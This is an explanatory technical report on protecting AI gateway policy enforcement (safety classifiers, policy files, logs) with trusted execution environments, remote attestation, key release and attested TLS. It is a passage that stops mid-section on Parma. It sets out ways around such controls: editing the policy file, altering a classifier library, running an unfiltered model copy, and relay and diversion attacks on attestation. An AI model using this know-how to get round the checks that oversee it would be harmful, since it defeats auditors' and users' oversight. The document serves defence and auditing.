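# Confidential computing for AI governance: protecting policy enforcement with trusted execution environments

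## What trusted hardware is asked to protect, and against whom

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and data crossing a network, but a program must hold its data in readable form to compute, and whoever controls an ordinary computer can read and change that data. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), written for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, defines the field as computation inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an area of a processor and its memory that the hardware closes to the machine's own operating system and administrators. "Attested" means that the hardware can send a remote party signed evidence of which code it started in the TEE.

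Chip makers built TEEs mainly so that customers could run sensitive work on somebody else's servers. In AI governance, TEEs protect the enforcement of rules that bind the company running the servers. An AI company may promise that its service refuses certain requests, screens its outputs and keeps a record, and a user or regulator may want evidence that the company keeps this promise even though it has administrator access to the machines.

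### The parties, and three ways around a rule

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes four roles. The developer writes the software. The operator runs the machines and their host software. The user sends requests remotely and has no physical access to the server. The auditor checks the service on behalf of others. One firm often holds more than one role. For example, an AI company that hosts its own model is both developer and operator. If it rents servers instead, the cloud provider is the operator and the AI company is a tenant, which still decides which software to start.

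Suppose a company serves a language model from its own servers. Every request passes through a gateway, a program that applies a policy file (written rules about who may ask for what), runs a safety classifier over the text, and writes a log entry. Only then does the request reach the model. The company's rules can fail in at least three ways:

- Attack A: an administrator edits the policy file, so that the gateway allows what it used to refuse.
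- Attack B: an attacker alters a software library that the gateway depends on, and the altered library reports every request as safe without running the classifier.
- Attack C: the operator leaves the gateway alone and runs a second, unfiltered copy of the model elsewhere.

Attack A takes a few minutes on an ordinary server. The gateway is a program and the policy is a file, so an administrator with access to root, the unrestricted account on a Linux machine, can edit the file and restart the program. They can also change the rules directly in memory or replace the program, then delete the log lines that recorded any of these changes.

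Moving the gateway into a virtual machine does not help much, because that only adds another layer with the same powers. This layer is the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what a fully privileged hypervisor can do to an ordinary virtual machine: read and write its memory, choose which physical memory backs it, inject interrupts, pause it, copy it, and control the devices it uses. Cloud companies guard against misuse of these powers with background checks, access audits and separated networks. Those measures may work well inside an honest firm, but outsiders have little beyond the firm's word that the measures exist and that nobody overrode them.

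### What a TEE adds to an ordinary computer

A TEE changes this by adding four things to the hardware: isolation, memory encryption, measurement and a key of the chip's own.

Isolation means that the processor checks attempts to use protected memory and blocks those from outside the enclave (one running instance of a TEE). Memory encryption protects data once it leaves the processor for the separate memory chips. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload, computes on the readable version inside the TEE, and encrypts the result on its way out. On AMD's server chips, a small separate processor on the same die generates a fresh key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The hypervisor cannot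 read that key, so an administrator who dumps the gateway's memory gets ciphertext.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the untrusted host copies the software image into memory, and the hardware computes the image's hash. If the image includes the policy file, editing the policy changes the hash, and anyone who knows the correct hash can detect attack A. If the gateway instead loads its rules from an ordinary disk after starting, without checking them, changing the rules does not change the hash.

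The chip signs a document called a quote, which contains the hash, so that the hash can serve as evidence to a remote verifier. The signing key derives from a unique secret that the manufacturer builds into each chip, and the manufacturer certifies the key. Gloria Z points out that without this certificate, the verifier would learn only that some key had signed some hash.

The measurement identifies the software but does not show how it behaves; Asad and colleagues describe it as "identity, not behavior". If the image contains a backdoor, the hardware still measures the image correctly, and a verifier who has not examined the code will not notice anything wrong.

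The enclave still depends on its host in many ways. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao in the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the host as a new kind of attacker that sits on the same machine and controls most of what the guest receives from the hardware. For example, the host could supply a false time or poor randomness. A gateway rule that lifts a restriction on a certain date depends on the clock being correct, and predictable random numbers can expose the keys that protect the gateway's log.

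### Why policy enforcement needs integrity first

The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to provide data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Data confidentiality means that outsiders cannot view data in use. The two integrity properties mean that they cannot add to, remove or alter that data or the running code, and these matter most for enforcing a policy. An administrator who can read everything in a gateway but change nothing cannot make it allow what its rules forbid, but one who can overwrite its memory may be able to, even if that memory is secret.

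Encryption alone does not protect the integrity of data. AMD introduced memory encryption for virtual machines in 2016 under the name SEV, and extended it to the processor's registers in 2017. Both versions assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", in the words of AMD (2020) in its white paper on the next version, SEV-SNP. But a malicious hypervisor can overwrite encrypted memory with junk, or save the ciphertext of a memory page and put it back later, which is a replay attack. Without decrypting anything, the gateway's host could save the page holding last month's permissive rules and restore it after the company had tightened them. The gateway would then apply the old rules.

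SEV-SNP therefore adds a guarantee that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. For each 4-kilobyte page of memory that a virtual machine may use, the hardware keeps a table entry recording who owns the page and where it should appear in the guest's memory. The processor checks every write against this table and rejects any that does not come from the owner. The guest must also approve each page before use, which stops the host from quietly substituting one page for another. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, uses authentication codes instead. According to Intel's white paper, the memory controller stores a 28-bit code with each small block of memory, and a mismatch terminates the virtual machine.

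Protecting integrity also requires confidentiality. The gateway holds a private key for its encrypted connections and may hold another for signing log entries. An administrator who could read these keys could impersonate the gateway or forge its log without changing the running code. Likewise, a user who wants privacy needs assurance about the code, because altered code can send the user's data out over the network.

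Code can have complete integrity in this sense and still contain ordinary bugs. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft from the American non-profit research organisation, excludes attacks that use a flaw in the application to change a value in valid memory, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. In these attacks, the code is exactly what the verifier expected, but it does the wrong thing when it receives hostile input.

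Two cryptographic methods need no trusted chip, but neither can yet replace TEEs for large models. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model. In June 2026, however, Gloria Z put the slowdown at "several orders of magnitude", and even a thousandfold slowdown would turn a two-second answer into one that takes more than half an hour. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates the speed of homomorphic encryption as low, compared with medium to high for TEEs, and notes that it alone does not ensure that the operator ran the correct operations.

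### Process enclaves, confidential virtual machines and Nitro Enclaves

Commercial TEEs differ in how much software they enclose, and in whom the user has to trust afterwards.

Intel SGX, the best-known process enclave, protects part of a single program. The developer splits the application into a trusted part, which runs in encrypted memory, and an untrusted part, which deals with the operating system and passes data in and out through narrow, predefined channels. The user must trust Intel and the code inside the enclave, but not the operating system. ANSSI considers the small amount of trusted code an advantage, since a reviewer can realistically read it. The drawbacks are the work of splitting the program, slow input and output, and no support for specialised hardware such as graphics processors (GPUs), which large models need. Many developers avoid the splitting by using frameworks that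 pack a whole application into the enclave, but this gives up much of the benefit.

A confidential virtual machine encloses an entire guest, including its operating system, so existing applications run without source code changes. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA all follow this model. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It excludes the hypervisor, host operating system and host firmware, but much remains inside it. With SEV-SNP, the TCB includes the AMD hardware and the firmware of AMD's on-chip security processor. With TDX, it includes Intel's processor, a signed Intel software module that mediates between the host and the protected guest, and the SGX enclave that signs attestation quotes. In every case, it also includes the guest's kernel, drivers, libraries and applications.

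ANSSI observed in October 2025 that cloud providers commonly supply both the firmware that boots a confidential virtual machine and the virtual security chip that records later boot stages, and that customers usually cannot inspect either. The agency concluded that no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines at the time let customers check all the software from firmware to application. It found that process enclaves were generally better in this respect, with some clouds leaving the customer in full control of the code.

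Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead draws the boundary between a customer's rented virtual server, called the parent instance, and a Nitro Enclave, which the customer creates from part of that server's memory and processors. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes the enclave as a virtual machine with its own kernel. The enclave has no permanent storage, remote login or outside network, only a local connection to the parent. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* states that even a root user on the parent cannot reach the data inside. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, accordingly treats the parent instance as the attacker to plan for.

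Nitro Enclaves serve a different purpose from SEV-SNP or TDX. On its security blog, AWS distinguishes two kinds of protection. The first protects customers from the cloud operator, and the second lets customers divide their own work into more and less trusted parts. Nitro Enclaves add the second kind. For protection from AWS itself, customers rely on the wider Nitro System, which AWS designs and runs. AWS says it designed Nitro-based servers with no mechanism for its operators to enter them. The support it cites in a slide deck, AWS (2026), includes its own published design papers, binding service terms and a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group. This is respectable evidence about AWS's conduct and engineering, but AWS remains in the trusted computing base.

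The choice of TEE for the gateway depends on whom outsiders distrust. If an AI company rents servers from AWS and outsiders worry about the company's staff, a Nitro Enclave puts the gateway beyond the staff's reach while it runs, with AWS as a third party between the company and the outsiders. If outsiders worry about AWS itself, a Nitro Enclave still requires them to trust AWS.

### What the vendors include and exclude

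Each vendor publishes a threat model, a statement of which attackers its design is meant to stop. The table below summarises the threat models for SEV-SNP and TDX and applies them to the gateway.

| Threat | Vendors' stated protection | What the vendors cover | Consequence for the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Inside | Access by host software to private memory and registers, whatever the account's rights | Cannot rewrite rules in memory; can still choose which image to start |
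| Hypervisor | Inside | Reading, corrupting, replaying and re-mapping private memory through software | Cannot restore old rules; still carries, delays or drops traffic |
| Other tenant | Partly inside | Direct access; many side channels remain | May infer something about prompts or keys |
| Altered dependency | Outside | Nothing: software inside the guest counts as trusted | Attack B succeeds if the approved image contains the altered library |
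| Person with physical access | Partly inside | Analysis of memory chips after power-off; only some attacks on running memory | An operator that owns the servers has this access |
| Chip vendor | Outside | Nothing: the design rests on the vendor's chips, firmware and keys | The vendor, or a thief of its keys, could vouch for a false measurement |
| Denial of service | Outside | Nothing: the host may stop or starve the guest | The operator can switch the gateway off |

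"Inside" records what the vendor set out to achieve, and products have a mixed record of achieving it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review by Google in collaboration with Intel, reports a flaw that let the hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely. Intel has since fixed it. ANSSI goes further and judges that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who face that threat to move to a provider they trust or to their own hardware. That advice makes sense for a company choosing a cloud, but it is less useful to an auditor or a user, who cannot choose the machines on which an AI company runs its model.

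The entry on other tenants is mixed because of side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access patterns, power use or repeated ciphertext. AMD leaves software developers to protect against several kinds of side channel. These leaks threaten secrets more than the enforcement of rules, although a leaked signing key would also endanger the log.

The row on altered dependencies follows from what vendors include in the trusted computing base. Intel's security specification for Linux guests includes the whole software stack inside the guest. If someone alters a library after approval, the measurement changes, provided it covers that library, and a careful verifier will notice. The verifier won't notice an alteration made before the developer built the image, because the approved measurement already includes it. MITRE proposes signature checks against poisoned images, but it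 assumes that nobody has stolen the developer's signing keys, and the checks can't detect an image that was already bad when the developer signed it.

Published positions differ most on physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts monitoring of the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, as a basic attack within the field's scope. AMD excludes attacks on that bus while the machine is running. Intel claims a defence against some active tampering with memory but none against physical replay. When researchers reported an attack that needs access to the motherboard, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack lay outside the published threat model. RAND's guide to AI security, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof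 against physical access", which the chip vendors' own documents contradict.

Cloud customers can tolerate the exclusion of physical attacks because the provider guards the building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the customer distrusts the provider as operator of the hypervisor but trusts it as keeper of the hardware. This division doesn't work when an AI company hosts its own service, because the company whose rules the auditor wants to verify also controls access to the server room. The auditor then needs some other safeguard, such as cameras, seals or an independent host.

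Denial of service does little harm to enforcement as long as the gateway is the only way to reach the model, since switching off the gateway also stops the service. The log is more exposed because the host can hold back entries on their way to an auditor. MITRE deals with a similar problem in attestation messages by requiring a regular signal and treating silence as a sign of compromise.

A service that somebody else wrote is harder to verify. ANSSI holds that users can never meaningfully attest a provider's own "confidential service", because the provider controls it entirely. Gloria Z is more hopeful, citing private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil in which the user's device checks the server's quote before sending any data. This check is useful only if the companies also publish records of their releases or give outsiders some way to audit the code. The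 disagreement depends on whether outsiders can inspect enough of the software to know what code an expected hash represents. If they can't, ANSSI's objection seems right even when the chip is secure.

The table omits attack C because it does not require breaching an enclave. The operator can start a second virtual machine on the same computer, or use another computer, and load the model there without the gateway. The quote from the first machine remains valid and accurate. Gloria Z notes that two confidential virtual machines cannot inspect each other, so the filtered copy cannot detect the unfiltered one. A user whose device requires the right quote will never reach the second copy by mistake, but the operator's staff and any customer willing to skip the check can use it freely.

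## How a machine proves what code it is running

A user or auditor who connects to the gateway over a network cannot inspect the machine it runs on, so they rely on remote attestation. This procedure begins when the machine boots and ends when the user or auditor decides whether to send data, hand over a key or close the connection.

### Roles and sequence

RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) architecture for remote attestation procedures (RATS), defines the roles. The attester is the machine that has to prove what code it is running, here the confidential virtual machine that holds the gateway. It produces evidence, which in confidential computing is the quote. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values (the measurements it expects) and endorsements (such as certificates from the chip vendor, which acts as endorser), then issues an attestation result. The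 relying party acts on that result. The reference value provider is usually the developer, but can be anyone able to derive the right hash from the source code.

A typical exchange runs as follows.

1. The hardware hashes the guest's image at launch. The software that starts first then hashes each later component before running it.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
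3. The guest places the nonce in the quote's field for the caller's data, often hashed together with a public key, and asks the hardware for a quote.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the firmware versions, the guest's settings and the caller's data as one document.
5. The verifier follows the certificates from the signing key up to the vendor's root key.
6. The verifier compares the contents with its reference values and looks for its own nonce.
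7. The relying party accepts or refuses.

The signing step differs between vendors. On AMD chips, the security processor signs the quote. Its key depends on both the chip's secret and the firmware version, so old and new firmware sign with different keys. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. Intel TDX first makes a report that only software on the same machine can check. A separate quoting enclave checks this report and signs the version sent off the machine. Sardar, Fossati and Frost criticise RATS in *SoK* for leaving such local attestation out of scope, which means that RATS vocabulary cannot fully describe Intel's scheme.

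RATS allows two routes for the evidence, and the choice affects whom the user has to trust. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the quote and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester takes its quote to the verifier first and then shows the result to anyone who asks. A phone app that accepts such a passport doesn't need to handle AMD's certificates, but it depends on whoever runs the verifier. If the AI company runs it, the user has to trust the company again. Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform for AI work, avoids this by making the client program both relying party and verifier. Its engineers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain this design in *TLS and TEEs*.

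### How one value stands for many components

A machine loads many components, and a quote has room for only a few hashes. The usual solution is a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite:

new value = Hash(old value, Hash(component))

Suppose the gateway's machine measures its kernel, its gateway program and its policy file, in that order. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones. The SHA-384 hashes that AMD uses, for example, have 96 hexadecimal digits.

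| Component | Its hash | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0000 |
| Kernel | 3a1f | Hash(0000, 3a1f) = 91d4 |
| Gateway program | b27c | Hash(91d4, b27c) = c608 |
| Approved policy file | 5e90 | Hash(c608, 5e90) = 7f2b |
| Edited policy file instead | e413 | Hash(c608, e413) = 18a5 |

If an administrator edits one line of the policy (attack A), the policy's hash changes from 5e90 to e413, and the register ends at 18a5. A verifier that expects 7f2b rejects the machine. To restore the expected value, the administrator would have to find an input that, when measured, turns 18a5 into 7f2b, which is infeasible with a secure hash function. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the final value.

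The final value shows that something changed but not what, so machines usually send a log of the component hashes with the quote. The log needs no separate protection, because the verifier can apply the formula to the logged hashes and check whether the result matches the signed value. Legitimate updates also change the value, so a company that revises its policy weekly has to publish a new reference value every week.

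The chain works only if each component measures the next one before giving it control. The hardware measures the first component, and every later measurement depends on software that has already been measured. Intel TDX provides registers for measurements of later components, while AMD SEV-SNP's quote covers only what the hardware measured at launch. Cocos AI therefore also checks the measurements of the firmware, bootloader and kernel in the registers of a TPM, a security chip that is often virtual in the cloud. As ANSSI's objection to virtual security chips implies, those registers are only as reliable as the party that supplies the chip.

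A measurement can also go out of date. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that confidential virtual machines attest a static state at boot and miss the details of what happens afterwards. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a measurement has to be both complete and reasonably fresh, and demonstrates attacks on several TEE frameworks in which the attacker reuses an enclave that was measured only at its start. If the gateway can reload its rules while running, it has to extend a register with the new file before applying it, or its quote will still describe the old rules.

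### The verifier's checklist

The verifier must do more than confirm that the signature is valid. Each check in the table below catches a problem that the others miss.

| Check | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | Anyone can write a quote in software and sign it with a home-made key |
| Measurement | A genuine chip vouches for any program at all, including a gateway with no rules |
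| Firmware version | A machine with a known, published hole passes as sound |
| Debug flag | The host reads and changes the guest's memory through a debugging interface, while the measurement stays correct |
| Freshness (the nonce) | An attacker replays a quote from before the rules changed |
| Caller's data | An attacker attaches a genuine quote to a key or connection of its own |

These gaps have appeared in practice. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel SGX platforms in 2022 still attested as trusted months after researchers had disclosed vulnerabilities in them. Cocos AI's policy file lets the client set a minimum firmware version and choose whether to check for revoked certificates, but someone has to keep those settings current.

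Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, could not ensure that quotes were fresh because its verifier sent the same number every time, according to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. An attacker with root access could save valid quotes while the machine was healthy and present them after tampering with it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a similar gap in Meta's Private Processing service. Someone who broke one session could have kept its attestation report and used it indefinitely, from any location, to run a fake server that WhatsApp clients would trust. Meta responded by including the random number from each client's opening message in the report.

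Other failures are programming errors. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists advisories for two products whose checking software failed although the hardware worked correctly. Cocos AI published the first in August 2026, with a severity of 9.1 on the ten-point CVSS scale. On AMD machines, its verifier could accept a quote in which the caller's data was empty or absent. The second, rated critical, concerns Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs containers (packaged programs) in confidential virtual machines. The policies that Contrast generated did not detect every substituted container image.

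### Releasing a key only to the right code

A failed check has an effect only if somebody acts on it. With key release, the machine receives a secret it needs for its work only after its quote has passed, so a failed check automatically prevents it from doing that work. For this reason, ANSSI recommends cryptographically tying the decryption of sensitive data to attestation.

For example, an auditor gives the gateway's log-signing key to a key broker, a service that holds secrets, with a policy listing the measurements for which the broker may release it. When the gateway's machine starts, it generates a key pair inside the enclave and asks the broker for a nonce. It then requests a quote that carries the public key and the nonce. On AMD and Intel chips, the quote's field for caller-supplied data holds only 64 bytes, so the enclave usually puts in a hash of the public key and nonce and sends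 the public key alongside the quote.

The broker runs every check on the list and confirms that the hash matches the public key it received. It then encrypts the log key with that public key and sends back the result. The hostile host can relay this reply but cannot read it, because only the enclave has the private key needed to decrypt it. If the administrator has edited the policy file, the measurement differs and the broker sends nothing. The altered gateway may still answer requests, but it cannot sign log entries that the auditor will accept.

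The same method can protect a model. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a developer who licenses an expensive model to a customer. The developer ships the weights (the model's learned numbers) encrypted and leaves the decryption key with a broker that runs in a confidential virtual machine. The customer's server must attest before it gets the key, and it decrypts the weights only in protected memory. A server that runs different software, or the same software with different start-up arguments, doesn't get the key and can't decrypt the weights.

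Confidential AI found this harder to build than it looks because its launch measurement covers a whole node, meaning a virtual machine that runs many containers, and is taken before those containers start. Two containers on one node therefore present the same measurement even if they run different programs. An operator could start its own container beside the gateway and ask the broker for the gateway's key. The software that assigns containers to nodes can tell them apart, but it runs outside the protected boundary and could misreport which is which. The company's solution is to give each workload its own identity, which the quote can include as caller's data.

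Key release also moves trust to whoever writes the broker's policy. An AI company that controls its own broker can approve a permissive gateway at any time. A broker also cannot take back a key after sending it, so a vulnerability discovered a week later exposes every key released in the meantime. For attack C, key release helps only if the operator never had the readable weights. That may be true of a customer who licensed the model, but not of the company that trained it.

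### Why a quote is hard to tie to a connection

Most users want to talk to the gateway rather than send it a key, so they use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. In TLS 1.3, the client and server each send one half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, g^x and g^y. Both can then compute the secret g^xy, but an eavesdropper cannot. They derive the connection's encryption keys from this secret and the messages exchanged so far. The server also sends a certificate and signs these messages with the matching private key, so the client knows who is at the other end.

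Anyone can copy a quote, so a client that receives a genuine one over an encrypted connection cannot yet tell whether the enclave that produced it is at the other end. The operator could be there instead, relaying the enclave's quote, because all of the enclave's traffic passes through the host.

Attested TLS is meant to close this gap, and designs differ mainly in when the enclave produces its quote. In pre-handshake attestation, the enclave produces the quote before the client connects. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes Intel's influential design, which embeds the quote in the server's certificate so developers did not have to change their TLS libraries. Sardar (2025) notes a drawback, which is that the quote is not fresh for each session. In intra-handshake attestation, the enclave produces the quote while the connection is being set up, and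 in post-handshake attestation, it does so after the encrypted channel exists.

Cocos AI uses the intra-handshake approach. Its client generates a 64-byte nonce and puts it in the field of the opening message that normally carries the server's hostname. The enclave makes a new key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, requests a quote over the hash, and places the quote in a certificate. The client then recomputes the hash and checks the quote against its policy. It skips the standard certificate check because the enclave usually signs the certificate itself.

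### Diversion: the right software on the wrong machine

That last shortcut leads to a weakness that *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes in Intel's design and in TLS-a, a proposed IETF successor. Both send the quote in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. The paper warns that an attacker could use one compromised TEE to attack attested TLS connections meant for other TEEs.

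ProVerif is a program that treats cryptography as perfect and searches for any sequence of messages by which an attacker who controls the network could break a stated goal. *Insights from formal analysis* (Sardar, 2025) reports its results for TLS-a and for a pre-handshake variant of Intel's design. Both designs kept the quote intact and protected the keys, but only TLS-a ensured that the quote was fresh. Neither authenticated the server or tied the quote to the secrets of a particular connection.

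The harm from diverting a request depends on which machine receives it. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for certifying which organisation a machine belongs to, argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible. This seems about right for request filtering, since an uncompromised machine with the same measurement applies the same rules. But diversion can also interfere with auditing, because the request may end up in a log that the auditor never sees. The direct remedy is to check an ordinary certificate as well as the quote. Proof of a machine's physical location, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) attempts to provide, would also help.

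### Relay: seven ways of binding, all of them broken

A separate paper by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference, concerns relay attacks. In a relay attack, the client accepts a genuine quote from the intended machine while the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker. Press reports such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* treated the two findings as one. The relay study started from a protocol model in which the researchers had already fixed the diversion attack, so that fixing one attack would not hide the other.

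The researchers modelled TLS 1.3 with the server as attester and tried seven choices for the caller's data. The table gives the uses that Sardar and colleagues listed in September 2026 and adds one. They listed no use for the client's TLS nonce, but *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) had attributed that choice to Meta's service in April. The "early exporter" is a value that TLS derives from the client's opening message.

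| Contents of the caller's data | Where used |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | An earlier version of Meta's service |
| Client's attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
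| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft on attested TLS |

The security goal is a correlation: if a client accepts a quote on a connection with secret x, and the enclave issued the same quote on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. Sardar applies this test at three levels of strength, to the shared secret g^xy, the client's key for handshake messages, and the client's key for application data. Passing at a stronger level implies passing at the weaker ones. According to Cocos AI, no existing product passed at even the weakest level.

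None of the seven choices includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. If the field holds only the client's TLS nonce, an attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine enclave, collect a valid quote and present it on its own connection, without stealing a key. Meta's fix after the Trail of Bits audit had this flaw. According to the auditors, adding the nonce stopped the reuse of old quotes, although Sardar disputes this. It did not show who was at the other end of the connection.

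Including the server's public key makes the attack much harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign its own exchange with the client. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the National Vulnerability Database's record of the flaw in Cocos AI, states this condition. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and the record lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit the processor's guesses about upcoming instructions) as ways to get the key. The attacker also has little time, because Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection.

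The quote cannot rule out such a theft. AMD's firmware signs whatever data the guest supplies, including the public key, without interpreting it, so the signature cannot show that nobody else holds the private key. Sardar and colleagues add that keys may leak without a break-in, for example if the guest generates them from poor random numbers. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

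Opinions differ on how serious this is. *TEE Anchor* argues that designs that bind session-specific data, such as the server's certificate, are also protected against relay by proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, where physical attacks are infeasible. Such proof addresses physical theft of keys, but Sardar notes that a key can also leak through a flaw in the code. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that their protocol's security "reduces entirely to this single assumption", but stress that an attacker must both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the network. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, blames one protocol construction and not the hardware, though he works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design.

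Sardar and colleagues compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 with lower scores for well-known attacks on TEE hardware, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field. The comparison is weak because, where the quote covers the public key, the relay attack first requires a stolen key, and one of the main ways to steal a key is the kind of hardware attack that scored lower. The empty caller's data in Cocos AI seems more alarming in practice, since a verifier that accepts it loses the binding even if no key has been stolen.

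### Vendors, the IETF and attestation after the handshake

The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI acknowledged the problem publicly in February 2026 and issued an advisory in March. The CVE record appeared three days later, when no patch was available. Cocos AI plans to tie the quote to the handshake through the server's signature message, and to explore post-handshake attestation later. In July, the maintainers of the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived their code, the IETF draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory. Privasys, another affected company, moved two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation in September. Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable that month.

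In post-handshake attestation, both ends derive a value from the established connection's secrets, and the enclave includes it in its quote. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the enclave, which yield different values, so the client rejects a relayed quote. Usama and Tiru (2026) propose a version that ties the quote, the certificate and the server's signature to the same connection. Sardar reports no known attacks on it, but this does not prove that none exist.

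This approach adds some delay and risks the client sending data before it has seen the quote. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) addresses this risk with a different design, which attests the server's half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange during the handshake. A client-side gate lets the opening message through but holds everything after it, including the prompt, until the quote passes verification. If verification fails, the gate discards the held messages.

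The IETF has a working group, SEAT, for the whole problem. Its charter, in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for attestation bound to a TLS 1.3 connection, with fresh evidence for each connection and ordinary server authentication alongside. It also requires the group to do formal analysis while it develops the specification, which Sardar calls a first for an IETF group. The charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages, which looks hard to reconcile with repairing intra-handshake designs through the server's signature message.

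The group has not chosen between attestation during the handshake and attestation after it. When participants raised the question in November 2025, an IETF area director said nothing was excluded yet, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. Supporters of attestation during the handshake have continued to revise their draft. Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, in *SEAT Architecture*, now propose a binding value specific to each session, while Sardar and colleagues object that the early-attestation draft still lacks a shared secret in its binding. They also argue that long connections need repeated attestation anyway, so a post-handshake mechanism would make attestation during the handshake redundant. In late September 2026, the only SEAT working-group document the IETF listed was a set of use cases. Both rival protocols were still individual proposals.

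## Placing the policy engine inside the protected boundary

A policy engine applies written rules to allow or block requests, outputs and actions. It often runs as an ordinary service, separate from the program it governs. Docker, for example, makes software that runs AI agents in sandboxes, which limit their access to the rest of the machine. According to Docker's *AI governance*, the rules are enforced outside the sandbox, so an agent cannot change or bypass them. Administrators can still change them. Docker's *Policy concepts* explains that local rules are set from the machine's command line and organisation-wide rules in an online console. Enforcing rules outside the sandbox therefore protects against a misbehaving agent but not against attack A, in which an administrator edits the gateway's policy file.

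Moving the gateway into a confidential virtual machine stops administrators from editing its memory. But cloud software usually comes in containers, and the host still chooses which containers to start and with which settings. An administrator could therefore boot a genuine virtual machine and then tell it to run a gateway container with an edited policy file.

### How Parma restricts the host's commands

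Microsoft researchers designed Parma to close this gap, and it now underlies confidential containers on Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft cloud service. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a group of containers shares a virtual machine with a program called the guest agent. Software on the host sends the agent commands to do things like mount a disk or start a program. An ordinary guest agent carries out these commands even inside a confidential virtual machine.

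As Confidential AI found with key release, a launch measurement does not cover containers that start later. *Confidential Container Groups* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues) describes a host that behaves properly until it has acquired secret information, then loads containers that open the group to attack. Adding more data to the attestation quote doesn't prevent this, because the host can load those containers after the verifier has checked it.

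Parma adds an execution policy, a file in which the customer lists the commands that the agent may carry out. This policy limits what the host can make the virtual machine do and is separate from the gateway's own rules, which limit what users can ask of the model.

1. The customer writes the policy and computes its hash.
2. At launch, the host gives the hash to AMD's security processor, which puts it in a 256-bit field of the quote called host data. Nobody can change this field while the machine runs.
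3. The host passes the policy itself to the guest, which hashes it again and compares the result with the host data.
4. The agent consults the policy before every governed command and refuses any that it does not allow.

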